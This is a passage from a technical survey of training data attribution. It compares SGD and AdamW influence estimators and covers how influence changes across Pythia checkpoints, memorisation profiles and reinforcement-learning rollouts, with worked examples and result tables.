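At the first step, the division leaves only the sign of the gradient, so removing the example has no immediate effect on θ, whereas the SGD formula predicts a gap of 1.5η. The parameters of the two runs actually diverge one step later, at a batch that doesn't contain the example, because their running averages now differ.

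### Following a change through three quantities

The corrected method, AdamW-influence, changes the gradient instead of the parameters. At the step s that uses example z, it replaces G_s with

G_s − α g(z; θ_s)/|B_s|

so that α = 0 gives the real run and α = 1 removes the example. Differentiating at α = 0 gives the first changes in θ, m and v, which we can write as δθ, δm and δv. Later steps carry them forward together:

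δG_t = H_t δθ_t

δm_t = β₁ δm_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) δG_t

δv_t = β₂ δv_(t−1) + 2(1 − β₂) G_t δG_t

δθ_(t+1) = (1 − η_t λ) δθ_t − η_t (D_t δm̂_t − S_t δv̂_t)

G_t, D_t and S_t multiply other vectors entry by entry. D_t = 1/(√v̂_t + ε) describes how the update responds to a change in m̂, and S_t = m̂_t/(2√v̂_t(√v̂_t + ε)²) describes how it responds to a change in v̂. Without the running averages, the scaling and weight decay, these equations reduce to multiplication by Z_t.

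MAGIC also accounts for AdamW, by applying automatic differentiation to the full update. Writing the derivatives out by hand allows a single backward pass to produce one vector for each use of an example, as in data value embedding. The user can again answer question A at the end of training by adding up the vectors for the uses inside the window. The running matrix must handle changes in θ, m and v, so it has three times as many entries as before, and the pass takes about three times as much computation. The published derivation drops two factors from the formula for the first step and multiplies matrices in the wrong order at one point, but the algorithm is correct in both places.

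Compression also has to change, because a random projection mixes the parameters and AdamW scales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, called a mask, and ignore the rest. For language models, they average the scores from ten masks.

AdamW-influence is still a linear approximation. In the two-step example, it correctly predicts no gap after step 0, but after step 1 it predicts −0.01η when the true gap is +0.125η. Here the removed example supplies three quarters of the batch gradient, far more than one example would normally contribute to a batch of 64.

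### Accuracy at different learning rates

For the main tests, Deng and colleagues trained two small networks, a convolutional one and a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 16 units, on 4,992 MNIST digits for one epoch, or 78 steps. For each of 200 examples, they retrained without one use of that example. They then compared the estimated and true effects using Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over 500 validation digits.

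| Learning rate | Fully connected: SGD formula | Fully connected: AdamW formula | Convolutional: SGD formula | Convolutional: AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

They also continued pretraining GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 512 examples of instructions and answers. For these models, they measured the true effects of 50 examples.

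| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula did better in every row, and for GPT-2 it raised the scores from weak to useful. The percentage gains can mislead, because the largest, 500%, is a rise from only 0.015 to 0.090 for the convolutional network. At the highest rate for Llama, even the corrected scores are too inaccurate to rank individual examples reliably.

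A test with SGD-trained networks confirmed that the benefit comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula reached 0.71 and the AdamW formula only 0.05. However, learning rates are not comparable between the SGD and AdamW runs, because AdamW's scaling makes small gradients produce much larger steps than they would under SGD.

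The Llama runs may also contain a configuration error that AdamW-influence doesn't correct. They used gradient clipping, which scales down any batch gradient whose length exceeds a limit. Removing an example can change the amount of scaling, but the derivation has no term for this. The learning rates in the table are also higher than those the runs would have reached. With 512 examples in batches of eight, the run had 64 steps, but the learning rate was scheduled to rise over the first 100, so it would have reached only about 64% of the stated value.

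### What remains after correcting the optimizer

Deng and colleagues divided the remaining error for the fully connected network into two parts. Nearly all of it came from error in the estimated parameter change, which they attribute to the linear approximation of the training updates. Very little came from the linear approximation of the validation loss or from system noise.

That part also includes the other shortcuts, though. The method replaces each Hessian with outer products of gradients, and for the convolutional network and the language models it uses only some of the parameters. In the SGD runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the parameters hardly move, so the linear approximation should be almost exact. Yet the matching formula reached 0.97 for the fully connected network and only 0.62 for the convolutional one, which suggests that the other shortcuts matter. The most likely reason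 is the mask that selects the parameters, since the settings for the fully connected network don't include one.

The estimates for the convolutional network also don't become steadily less accurate as the learning rate rises. Under SGD, the correlation was 0.60 at 10⁻⁴, 0.81 at 10⁻³ and 0.39 at 10⁻². The mask may lose less information in some runs than in others, which would hide the effect of the learning rate.

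The audit does not measure system noise separately either. The noise is part of a small remainder that also contains the higher-order terms of the loss. Training twice with identical settings and comparing the results would measure it directly. This check would be most useful at low learning rates, where removing one example changes the loss so little that rounding could affect the result treated as ground truth.

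### Learning rate and distance

For both MNIST networks, the error in the estimated parameters was larger at higher learning rates throughout training. It was smaller for examples used closer to the end, because the linear approximation's errors had fewer steps to build up. When only a few steps remained, the estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

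The GPT-2 results show how the two factors combine. Deng and colleagues trained the model for three epochs on either 512 or 1,024 passages of 256 tokens, in batches of 32, for a total of 48 or 96 steps. The table gives the rank correlations for the AdamW formula.

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Doubling the length of the run halved the correlation at the highest rate and barely changed it at the lowest. The longer run also had more data, but if that had caused the drop, the correlation should have fallen at the lowest rate too.

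A short window is therefore easier for question A if we measure the effect at the window's end, because the estimate then has to track the effect of a removal for at most the length of the window. If we measure at the end of training, every later step adds error. Question B doesn't become easier in the same way, because even a short window late in training depends on effects that began at step 0. This error doesn't arise for question C.

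These experiments are much shorter than the windows people usually want to study. A 1,000-step window is more than ten times as long as the longest run, and a method that works over 48 steps at a high learning rate may be useless over 1,000.

### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a rough measure of the error for each example, which they call an error proxy. For parameter i at step t, the new error has a size of about

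η_t (‖δθ_t‖²/√v̂_(t,i) + [H_t δθ_t]_i²/v̂_(t,i))

The first term arises because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, which happens with any optimizer. The second arises because v contains squared gradients, so it is specific to optimizers like Adam. The full derivation carries each step's error forward to the end of the run, but the tested version adds up the errors without carrying them forward.

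On the two MNIST networks, at learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, the rank correlation between the proxy and the true error across all 4,992 examples was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore use the proxy to identify which scores to distrust. However, it only ranks the scores by likely error and can't give a margin of error, because the formula leaves out unknown constants.

The proxy may succeed partly because it grows with the square of an example's estimated effect, and large effects naturally have large errors. Ranking the examples by the length of δθ alone might work nearly as well, but Deng and colleagues don't report that comparison. The proxy also measures the error in all the parameters, including errors that don't affect the behaviour in question.

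Computing the proxy for a whole dataset takes more work than computing the scores. The backward pass gives each example's effect at the end of the run, but the proxy depends on δθ_t at every intermediate step. Like the correction for repeated use, this requires a separate vector for each example and one Hessian-vector product per example per step.

If an example's effect stays about the same size after the example is used, the formula implies that the error after k steps is roughly proportional to η k ‖δθ‖². The effect δθ is proportional to η, so the error relative to the effect grows as η² k. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as many steps would move the model about as far, with half the relative error.

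### Looking a few steps ahead

The same trade-off appears when people use influence to choose data during training. At each step of the look-ahead experiment, Deng and colleagues drew 64 candidate digits, estimated how each would affect the validation loss K steps later, and trained on the best 32. They trained the fully connected network this way for 20 epochs and compared test errors for K = 2, 5, 10 and 25.

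| Learning rate | Best K |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 |

They explain the pattern by arguing that a longer horizon captures more of an example's later effect, and that a lower learning rate keeps the estimate usable for longer because error builds up more slowly. But the model also moves less per step at a lower rate, so useful differences between candidates may just take more steps to appear. The best horizon at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ was the longest they tried, so the true optimum could be longer.

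For Llama 3.2-1B, they compared this kind of selection with a method that scores examples over a complete training run and then retrains on the best ones. The table gives perplexity on questions in several languages, after full fine-tuning on a sample of the Tulu 3 instruction data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Selection method | Half the data kept | 80% kept |
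|---|---|---|
| TracIn, complete run | 2.15 | 2.18 |
| SGD formula, during training | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| AdamW formula, complete run | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| AdamW formula, during training | 1.89 | 1.93 |

Selection during training used a horizon of only two steps. It clearly beat selection based on the complete run when half the data was kept, but when 80% was kept the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The horizon isn't the only difference between the two methods, because selection during training responds to what the current model still has to learn, while the other method relies on scores from an earlier run on different data. The experiment therefore supports selecting with the right optimizer more strongly than any particular horizon.

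### Why the same estimator scored 0.90 and 0.40

Xu and Wu tested SGD-influence, under the name Dynamic Influence Tracker, on small networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens and obtained an average Kendall's tau of 0.90. On the same task, Hara and colleagues obtained only 0.45 and Shi and colleagues 0.40. All three used the same formula, so the difference must come from the experiments.

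Several possible explanations don't fit the results. Chance is unlikely, because Shi and colleagues averaged 20 seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. Repeated use of the examples isn't the main cause either, because correcting for it barely changed their result. Network size doesn't explain why Hara and colleagues got 0.45, because they used two layers of eight units, as Xu and Wu did. Shi and colleagues should also have had an advantage from their number of examples, because removing one of 400 is a smaller change than removing one of 256.

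The learning rate and the number of steps are better candidates for explaining the gap. Xu and Wu refer readers to their published code for these settings, and Shi and colleagues give them for logistic regression but not for the network in this test. In Deng and colleagues' audit, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.97 to 0.35 for a fully connected network trained with SGD. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.90 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.99, and a tau of 0.40 to about 0.57. A change of learning rate alone could therefore account for most of the gap.

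A second experiment by Shi and colleagues also points to the training setup. They tested two simpler estimators after different numbers of epochs on MNIST, with batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Epochs | TracIn | Data value embedding | Data value embedding, corrected for repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 32 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

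Data value embedding only approximates SGD-influence, yet it scored well above 0.40 even after 32 epochs. Shi and colleagues don't name the model, and a simpler one would make the task easier. In the same table, TracIn did slightly better than uncorrected data value embedding after four epochs, but by epoch 32 its ranking had no useful relation to the true ranking. This is consistent with TracIn not accounting for later training steps.

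Other results from the same group suggest that unreported settings can change tau greatly. With logistic regression on clean digits, SGD-influence reached a tau of 0.97. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the pixels reduced this to 0.38, but noise five times as strong reduced it only to 0.68. If the estimator and the retrained models use the same noisy images, such slight noise should hardly matter, and more of it shouldn't help. Something else probably changed between these tests.

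The spread of the true effects may also play a part. Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart, so once a network has learned the task, removing a single example usually changes the loss very little. Kendall's tau gives every pair of examples equal weight, including pairs whose true effects are nearly identical. Small errors can therefore scramble much of the ranking without affecting the few examples with large effects. Two experiments with equally accurate estimates could get different taus because one had more of these near-ties.

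Running each group's code with the other's settings would show which explanation is right. Meanwhile, neither 0.90 nor 0.40 is a good prediction for a new model. Testing the estimator on the new model's own training run is safer. This means retraining the window perhaps 50 times, leaving out a different example each time, and comparing the results with the estimates.

### What one run says about another seed

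Even a perfect estimate describes only one run, and the result can depend on the order of the data. The one-parameter run from earlier uses *a* twice and *b* twice, which allows six possible orders. The table shows how removing *a* changes the final parameter in each.

| Order of the examples | a removed from the whole run | a removed from [2, 4] only |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, a, b (the original run) | −0.625 | −0.375 |
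| a, a, b, b | −0.375 | 0 |
| a, b, b, a | −1.125 | −0.875 |
| b, a, a, b | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| b, a, b, a | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| b, b, a, a | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | −0.938 | −0.625 |

The original run understates the average effect by a third for the whole run and by 40% for the window. The answers also vary more for the window, with a standard deviation of 78% of the average, compared with 41% for the whole run. This is partly because the window can contain example a twice, once or not at all.

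Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional attribution, which accounts for this variation by measuring how removing an example would change the distribution of models that different seeds produce. Removal might shift the average prediction or make predictions more or less variable. Under this view, a result from a single run is one draw from a distribution of results, and its accuracy for that run doesn't show how close it is to the average.

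The audit's error bars show how much the estimator's accuracy varied between runs. For the convolutional network at a rate of 10⁻⁴, the correlation of 0.51 varied by only 0.02 over ten runs, so the estimator was about equally accurate each time. An example could still have been helpful in one run and harmful in the next.

Xu and Wu's retraining study leaves a similar gap. They report what share of examples became more or less influential during training, averaged over 16 seeds, but not whether these were the same examples with each seed. If the late bloomers change from seed to seed, late blooming depends on the run rather than the example. Their existing retraining results should be enough to check this if they followed the same 256 examples with every seed.

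Variation between seeds doesn't matter to someone investigating why a particular model behaves as it does, because they only need an example's effect in the run that produced it. But deciding which examples to leave out of the next run requires an average over seeds. If an example's effect varies between seeds by as much as its average size, 16 runs give that average with an uncertainty of about 25%.

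When averaging influence over runs for a window, the user also has to decide what may vary between runs. In a run that makes one pass through the data, changing the order usually moves an example out of the window, so most of the values in an average over all orders are zero. It is more informative to keep the example at its original step and vary the initial parameters and the other examples, which estimates the usual effect of using the example at that stage of training.

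## Language models: how influence changes from checkpoint to checkpoint

Few people can afford to retrain a language model to test an attribution method, even over a short window. But some developers publish many checkpoints from pretraining. The Pythia suite, for example, has 154 per model and a record of the text used at each step. Three studies have used Pythia to follow influence through pretraining without tracking the effect of removing an example from one step to the next. Each uses a substitute that is easier to calculate, and the choice of substitute affects which of the three window questions the study can answer.

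### Sampling models around a checkpoint

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, calculate influence separately at each checkpoint. They use the local Bayesian influence function (BIF), which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed for single checkpoints. It replaces the model at checkpoint θ_c with a cloud of similar models. A model has a higher probability in this cloud if its training loss is low and its parameters are close to θ_c:

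p(θ) ∝ exp(−(sum over training examples of w_z ℓ(z; θ)) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ_c‖²)

The weights w_z are normally 1, and γ sets how tightly the cloud gathers around the checkpoint. Raising w_z slightly shifts the cloud towards models with a lower loss on example z. The BIF is the rate at which this changes the average loss on another example z':

BIF(z, z') = −Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z'))

The covariance appears because w_z enters the probability only through the factor exp(−w_z ℓ(z)). Differentiating the average of ℓ(z') with respect to w_z gives the product of the average losses on z and z' minus the average of their product. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the cloud, the BIF is negative, so extra weight on z would lower the loss on z'.

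To estimate the covariance, the software draws models from the cloud:

1. Start with the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Record the loss on every example of interest.
3. Take a small gradient step on a random training batch, with an added pull towards the checkpoint and some random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, in several independent runs, and calculate how the recorded losses vary together.

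This method needs no Hessian. A language model's loss is a sum over tokens, so the same draws also give the influence of every token on every other token. For Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the suite, Lee and colleagues used four runs of 200 draws on 600 sequences of 55 tokens.

Kreer and colleagues show that if the checkpoint is at a minimum and the loss around it is roughly quadratic, the BIF's leading term is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. Like the influence function, the BIF doesn't account for when training used an example. It also gives scores to text that training hasn't reached yet. Lee and colleagues interpret such a score as the effect of introducing a little of that text.

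The BIF therefore answers none of the three window questions. Subtracting its value at t1 from its value at t2 doesn't answer question B either, because the two values describe separate hypothetical changes to the data, while question B is about how the effect of a single removal develops through the window.

The BIF's accuracy also depends on the model. Kreer and colleagues compared how well the BIF and an influence function based on EK-FAC predict the results of retraining. The two were about equally good for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. For Pythia-14M fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the BIF's best LDS in a wide search over sampler settings was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain dot product of gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling for language models and expect better samplers to close it.

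### Why influence might peak between stages

Lee and colleagues expect influence to change most when a model enters a new stage of learning. They base this on singular learning theory, which studies models whose best parameters aren't a single isolated point. In this theory, the probability a Bayesian learner assigns to different parameters can shift abruptly from one region of parameter space to another as the learner sees more data.

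Suppose that a share π of the probability is in the new region and the rest is in the old one. The covariance between two losses then has two parts. One is the average covariance within the regions. The other comes from the difference between them:

π(1 − π) × (change in average loss on z) × (change in average loss on z')

If moving to the new region lowers the loss on z from 3 to 1 and the loss on z' from 2 to 1, the second part is 0.02 when π is 0.01, rises to 0.5 when π is 0.5, and then falls as π increases further. The peak is highest for the examples whose losses differ most between the regions. If the move lowers one loss and raises the other, the second part is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

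The theory describes Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to SGD is the main theoretical gap. Another difficulty is that the sampler stays near the checkpoint, so it may never visit both regions. If it doesn't, it can't measure the part that is supposed to peak.

Influence can also change sign without a new stage. In the one-parameter model, suppose the cloud is a normal distribution with variance 0.01, and consider the BIF between example a, at x = 2, and a test example at x = 0. With the cloud centred on θ = −1, the BIF is about −0.03, because both examples pull θ upwards. At θ = 1 it is about +0.01, because they now pull in opposite directions. The loss has a single minimum throughout, and the sign changes because θ has moved past the test example.

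### A network that learns a hierarchy

Lee and colleagues first tested their prediction on a small network with known stages of learning. The network has two linear layers and trains for 10,000 epochs on eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine, each with 15 features. Every step uses all eight objects. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

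While the network was learning what animals have in common, training on the dog helped it predict the sparrow's features. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. This harmful influence was greatest as the network's internal representations of the two groups split apart.

Retraining without the dog and comparing the two runs' losses throughout training gave similar curves. This comparison measures the gap used in question B, so here the BIF did track a real removal. The match is partly due to selection, because the published curves use the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. However, a separate mathematical derivation for this network predicted the same pattern. A damped influence function, recalculated as training progressed, also showed it, so the pattern doesn't depend on the Bayesian method.

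They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points, and added up the change in loss over those epochs. This directly tests question A over a short horizon. Removing the dog around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning the cat, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Both times matched extremes in the BIF. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier, as expected from the order of the stages. The test shows that the effect during the removal depends on when the removal happens, but it doesn't measure how much of that effect lasts until the end of training. Removing one of eight objects is also a far larger change than removing one passage from a pretraining corpus.

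### Delimiters and repeated patterns in Pythia

For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens by their role in the text, such as opening delimiters, closing delimiters and the ends of words. One class was induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens appears again in the same text. A model that has learned induction can use the first occurrence to predict the second token when the pair reappears. Lee and colleagues then scaled the BIF to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged it between classes.

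The influence of induction tokens on one another began to strengthen as early as step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps, then weakened. An earlier study of Pythia's internal circuits found a similar rise and decline in induction.

Training on opening delimiters helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, very early in training, but the effect soon reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to tell them apart. These results average over all delimiter types. When they separated the types, training on opening brackets came to help the model predict closing brackets of the same type, and vice versa, for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

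The public checkpoints are too far apart to show in detail how induction develops, so the researchers trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply, while influence between the first halves didn't change. The rise came as the model formed induction heads, which look up what followed a token earlier in the sequence and predict it again. A standard score for induction heads began to rise just before the influence did, so the BIF detected the transition but did not give advance warning.

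An intervention provides stronger evidence that timing matters. Lee and colleagues trained a three-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and, in each modified run, multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window. All runs used the same initial parameters and data order. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight at steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 made them form as early as step 5,000, while extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming. The early effects therefore did not simply fade, since those runs should then have resembled the unmodified one.

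This is question A for a whole class of tokens, except that the tokens are given more weight instead of being removed. We can't assume that removing them would have had the opposite effect, because the change is large and the response may not be linear. The paper doesn't report runs with other seeds, so the exact boundaries of the sensitive period are uncertain.

Lee and colleagues warn that whole-run methods can hide such reversals, because helpful and harmful effects cancel in the total. The warning applies to a single total score, but data value embedding and the version of MAGIC with separate weights keep a separate term for each time an example is used.

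### Distance to the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues use the finished model as a fixed reference for all stages. They score a training step by how much it reduces the squared distance to the final parameters:

score of step t = ‖θ_T − θ_t‖² − ‖θ_T − θ_(t+1)‖²

If u is the update at step t, this equals 2u · (θ_T − θ_t) − ‖u‖². The first part rewards updates that point towards the final parameters, and the second penalises large ones. To divide the score among the examples in a batch, Nishida and colleagues assume plain SGD, so that each example z contributes u_z = −(η_t/|B_t|) g(z; θ_t) to the update. Its score is

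2u_z · (θ_T − θ_t) − u_z · u

No validation set or test example is necessary. The one-parameter run ends at 0.625 and gives these scores:

| Step | Example used | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0.391 | 0.141 | +0.250 |
| 1 | b | 0.141 | 0.016 | +0.125 |
| 2 | a | 0.016 | 0.391 | −0.375 |
| 3 | b | 0.391 | 0 | +0.391 |

Step 2 has a negative score because it takes θ past its final value. But the final value itself depends on that step, since skipping it would have ended the run at 0.25. The score treats the endpoint as fixed, whereas removing an example moves it. (The score for step 2 equals the answer to question A for the window [2, 4] only by chance.)

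The measure is closest to question C, with the direction toward the final parameters as a changing query vector. Scores are in units of squared distance in parameter space, so a high score doesn't mean that the example improved the model's predictions.

When only checkpoints are available, Nishida and colleagues calculate each example's gradient at the last checkpoint before the example was used. Their formula becomes 2u_z · (θ_T − θ_mid), where θ_mid is halfway between the checkpoints before and after that use. To test this shortcut, they reran three intervals of Pythia-70M's training and saved every step. The rank correlation between the shortcut's scores and the step-by-step scores was 0.59 at around step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. These results support using checkpoints later in training, but they don't test whether assuming SGD is valid for models trained with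 an adaptive optimizer.

### Which text scored highly, and when

The study covers 18 configurations. Six are Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The other 12 come from PolyPythias, a set of Pythia runs repeated with different seeds. Nine of these have 160 million parameters and three have 410 million. Some of the smaller runs change only the initial parameters or only the order of the data.

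For Pythia-1.4B, Nishida and colleagues took 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas in each interval and looked at the highest and lowest 5% of scores. In the first half of training, science and computing made up much of the lowest 5%. Later, their share of the highest 5% grew, and books and literature became more common in the lowest 5%. Difficult text mattered most in the middle of training, when the hardest fifth of examples received about 25% of the total normalised score and the easiest fifth received about 15%.

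The results by model size only partly support Nishida and colleagues' description of the shift from literature to science and technology as broadly consistent across configurations. The lowest-scoring group changed in this way for models with at least 410 million parameters. For the two smallest sizes, which account for 11 of the 18 configurations, the share of science and technology in that group rose towards the end. The highest-scoring group did not change in a single direction across the six sizes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may pass through the same phases more slowly.

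Changing the seed made less difference, except in one 410M run where training had failed. Changing the order of the data altered the pattern slightly more than changing the initial parameters did.

The shift also depends on how one measures influence. When Nishida and colleagues used TracIn-style scores for held-out text from four subject areas, the pattern varied by area and the shift didn't appear consistently. They note that some developers already use more mathematics and code late in pretraining, a practice their results seem to support. But they didn't change the data mixture in any run, so the study doesn't establish whether the practice improves a model.

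### How the reference checkpoint can reverse the ranking

The final parameters are partly arbitrary, because the developers could have stopped training earlier. Nishida and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores for Pythia-1.4B with four other checkpoints as the endpoint. They compared the new scores with the original ones in five intervals, which started at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000.

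| Reference checkpoint | Average rank correlation with original scores | Overlap in the top 5% | Intervals after the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% | 4 of 5 |
| 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% | 3 of 5 |
| 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% | 1 of 5 |
| 140,000 | 0.997 | 97% | none |

With the earliest reference, the ranking was largely reversed, and the last column suggests why. Once training has passed the reference checkpoint, an update that moves the model towards its final parameters will usually move it away from the reference, so the score changes sign. Most of the intervals tested against the two early references came after the reference checkpoint. The averages therefore don't show how much the choice of endpoint matters for intervals before it, which someone comparing two possible stopping points would want to know. Separate results for each interval would show this. The last row does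 show that stopping 3,000 steps earlier would hardly have changed the scores.

### Memorisation profiles

In 2024, Lesci and colleagues had already measured how the effect of pretraining text changes over time, using a method from economics instead of gradients. They measured how much better a model predicts a text because it was trained on that text. This requires a comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the text. No such model exists, so they estimated its performance from held-out text.

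Comparing the two kinds of text directly would be misleading if one were easier to predict. The difference-in-differences design compares their changes instead. With Y for the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts text better, the estimate is

effect = (Y_later − Y_before for the training text) − (Y_later − Y_before for the held-out text)

"Before" is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the text, and "later" can be any checkpoint after that. The following invented numbers show the calculation:

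| | Before | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | −4,300 | −4,180 | +120 |
| Held-out text | −4,500 | −4,400 | +100 |

The estimated effect is +20. A direct comparison at the later checkpoint would have given +220, mostly because the training text was easier from the start.

The design depends on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without training on the training text, the model would have improved on it by the same average amount as on the held-out text. This is weaker than assuming that both kinds of text are equally difficult, but it can fail if the model improves faster on one kind than the other. For example, the held-out set might contain more computer code, which the model might learn late. The second assumption, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This is safe if the text hasn't appeared earlier in the data.

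Lesci and colleagues applied the design to six Pythia models, covering training up to step 95,000, when the first pass through the data ends. Because most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they treated all the text a model trained on between one checkpoint and the next as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and used 2,000 held-out sequences for comparison. The results form a table, called the memorisation profile, with a row for each group and a column for each checkpoint.

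The effect right after training on a group was stronger early in the run and followed the learning rate. It then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. Larger models retained more, while the smallest had no detectable lasting effect. By the end of the first pass, many groups had no statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggested that a high learning rate makes the model memorise new text quickly but also overwrite older text. The 12-billion-parameter model had a similar profile to the 410-million-parameter one, so developers could predict memorisation in a large model from a much smaller one.

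Each sequence appears only once in the first pass, so leaving it out of its own window is the same as leaving it out of the run. A single entry in the profile therefore answers question A, and the difference between two entries in the same row answers question B. Both answers are averages for a group and cover only the model's ability to predict the text it trained on, so they can't show the effect of removing one particular passage or how that passage affects predictions about other text. Even the "immediate" effect includes some fading, because the model may have trained on a sequence up to 1,000 steps before the checkpoint.

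### From observation to randomised text

Later work replaced the assumption of parallel trends with an experiment. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. Because the choice was random, the texts left out are a fair comparison for those inserted. They argue that studies of existing models can measure memorisation precisely only where the data naturally contain this kind of randomness, and cite the work of Lesci and colleagues as an example.

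In six of Wei and colleagues' models, each with a billion parameters, the added text appeared only during particular phases of pretraining. The models could forget text that didn't appear again. Like Lesci and colleagues before them, Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. Their experiment addresses question A for groups of texts, using real training runs and memorisation as the measure.

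A text can still influence a model that has forgotten it. Wang and colleagues estimated that the first of their three pretraining phases had a very strong effect on the final validation loss, so a model might lose the wording of an early text but keep what it learned from it.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the advantage of recent text to test where a model came from. If a developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model's predictions should not correlate with the order of the examples, but a model derived from the developer's should tend to give later examples a higher likelihood. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open family of language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance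 was at most about one in 100 million.

Traces of the training order can therefore remain after fine-tuning, even though Lesci and colleagues found no significant effect for many groups at the end of the first pass. Both results can hold because a trend across a large sample can be clear even when the effect in any group of 100 sequences is too small to detect. The likelihoods of individual examples are so noisy that the test provides little information about any one of them.

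## Reinforcement learning: when the model produces its own training data

The estimates so far assume that removing an example leaves later batches unchanged, which is true for a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its training data as it learns, so removing an example changes the model's behavior and therefore the data it later trains on.

A policy is the model's rule for choosing actions. It gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A rollout is a record of one run of the policy, such as one attempt at a game or one response to a prompt. In each round of training, the current policy fills an empty buffer with new rollouts, and the optimizer then makes many updates using those rollouts.

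A round is therefore a natural window. Its data can't change once the updates begin, so removing a record means the same thing as in ordinary SGD if we measure the effect at the end of the round. Each record also belongs to only one round, so leaving it out of that round is the same as leaving it out of the whole run. The difficulty arises when the updated policy collects the next buffer.

### Explaining a checkpoint by its latest buffer

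Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this difficulty by attributing each checkpoint's behaviour only to the buffer just before it. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each round can move the policy. In their game experiments, a buffer held 2,048 records, and the optimizer went through it ten times in batches of 64, making 320 updates per round. Each record contains a situation s, an action a, the reward and an advantage Â, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that situation.

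The user chooses one of two targets to explain:

- For a single action, the target is log π_θ(a | s), where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s.
- For overall performance, the target is the average of Â(s, a) log π_θ(a | s) over the buffer. It rises when better-than-average actions become more likely.

Each record is scored by applying TracIn to the chosen target over that one round, which answers question C. A record with a negative score for the performance target counts as harmful.

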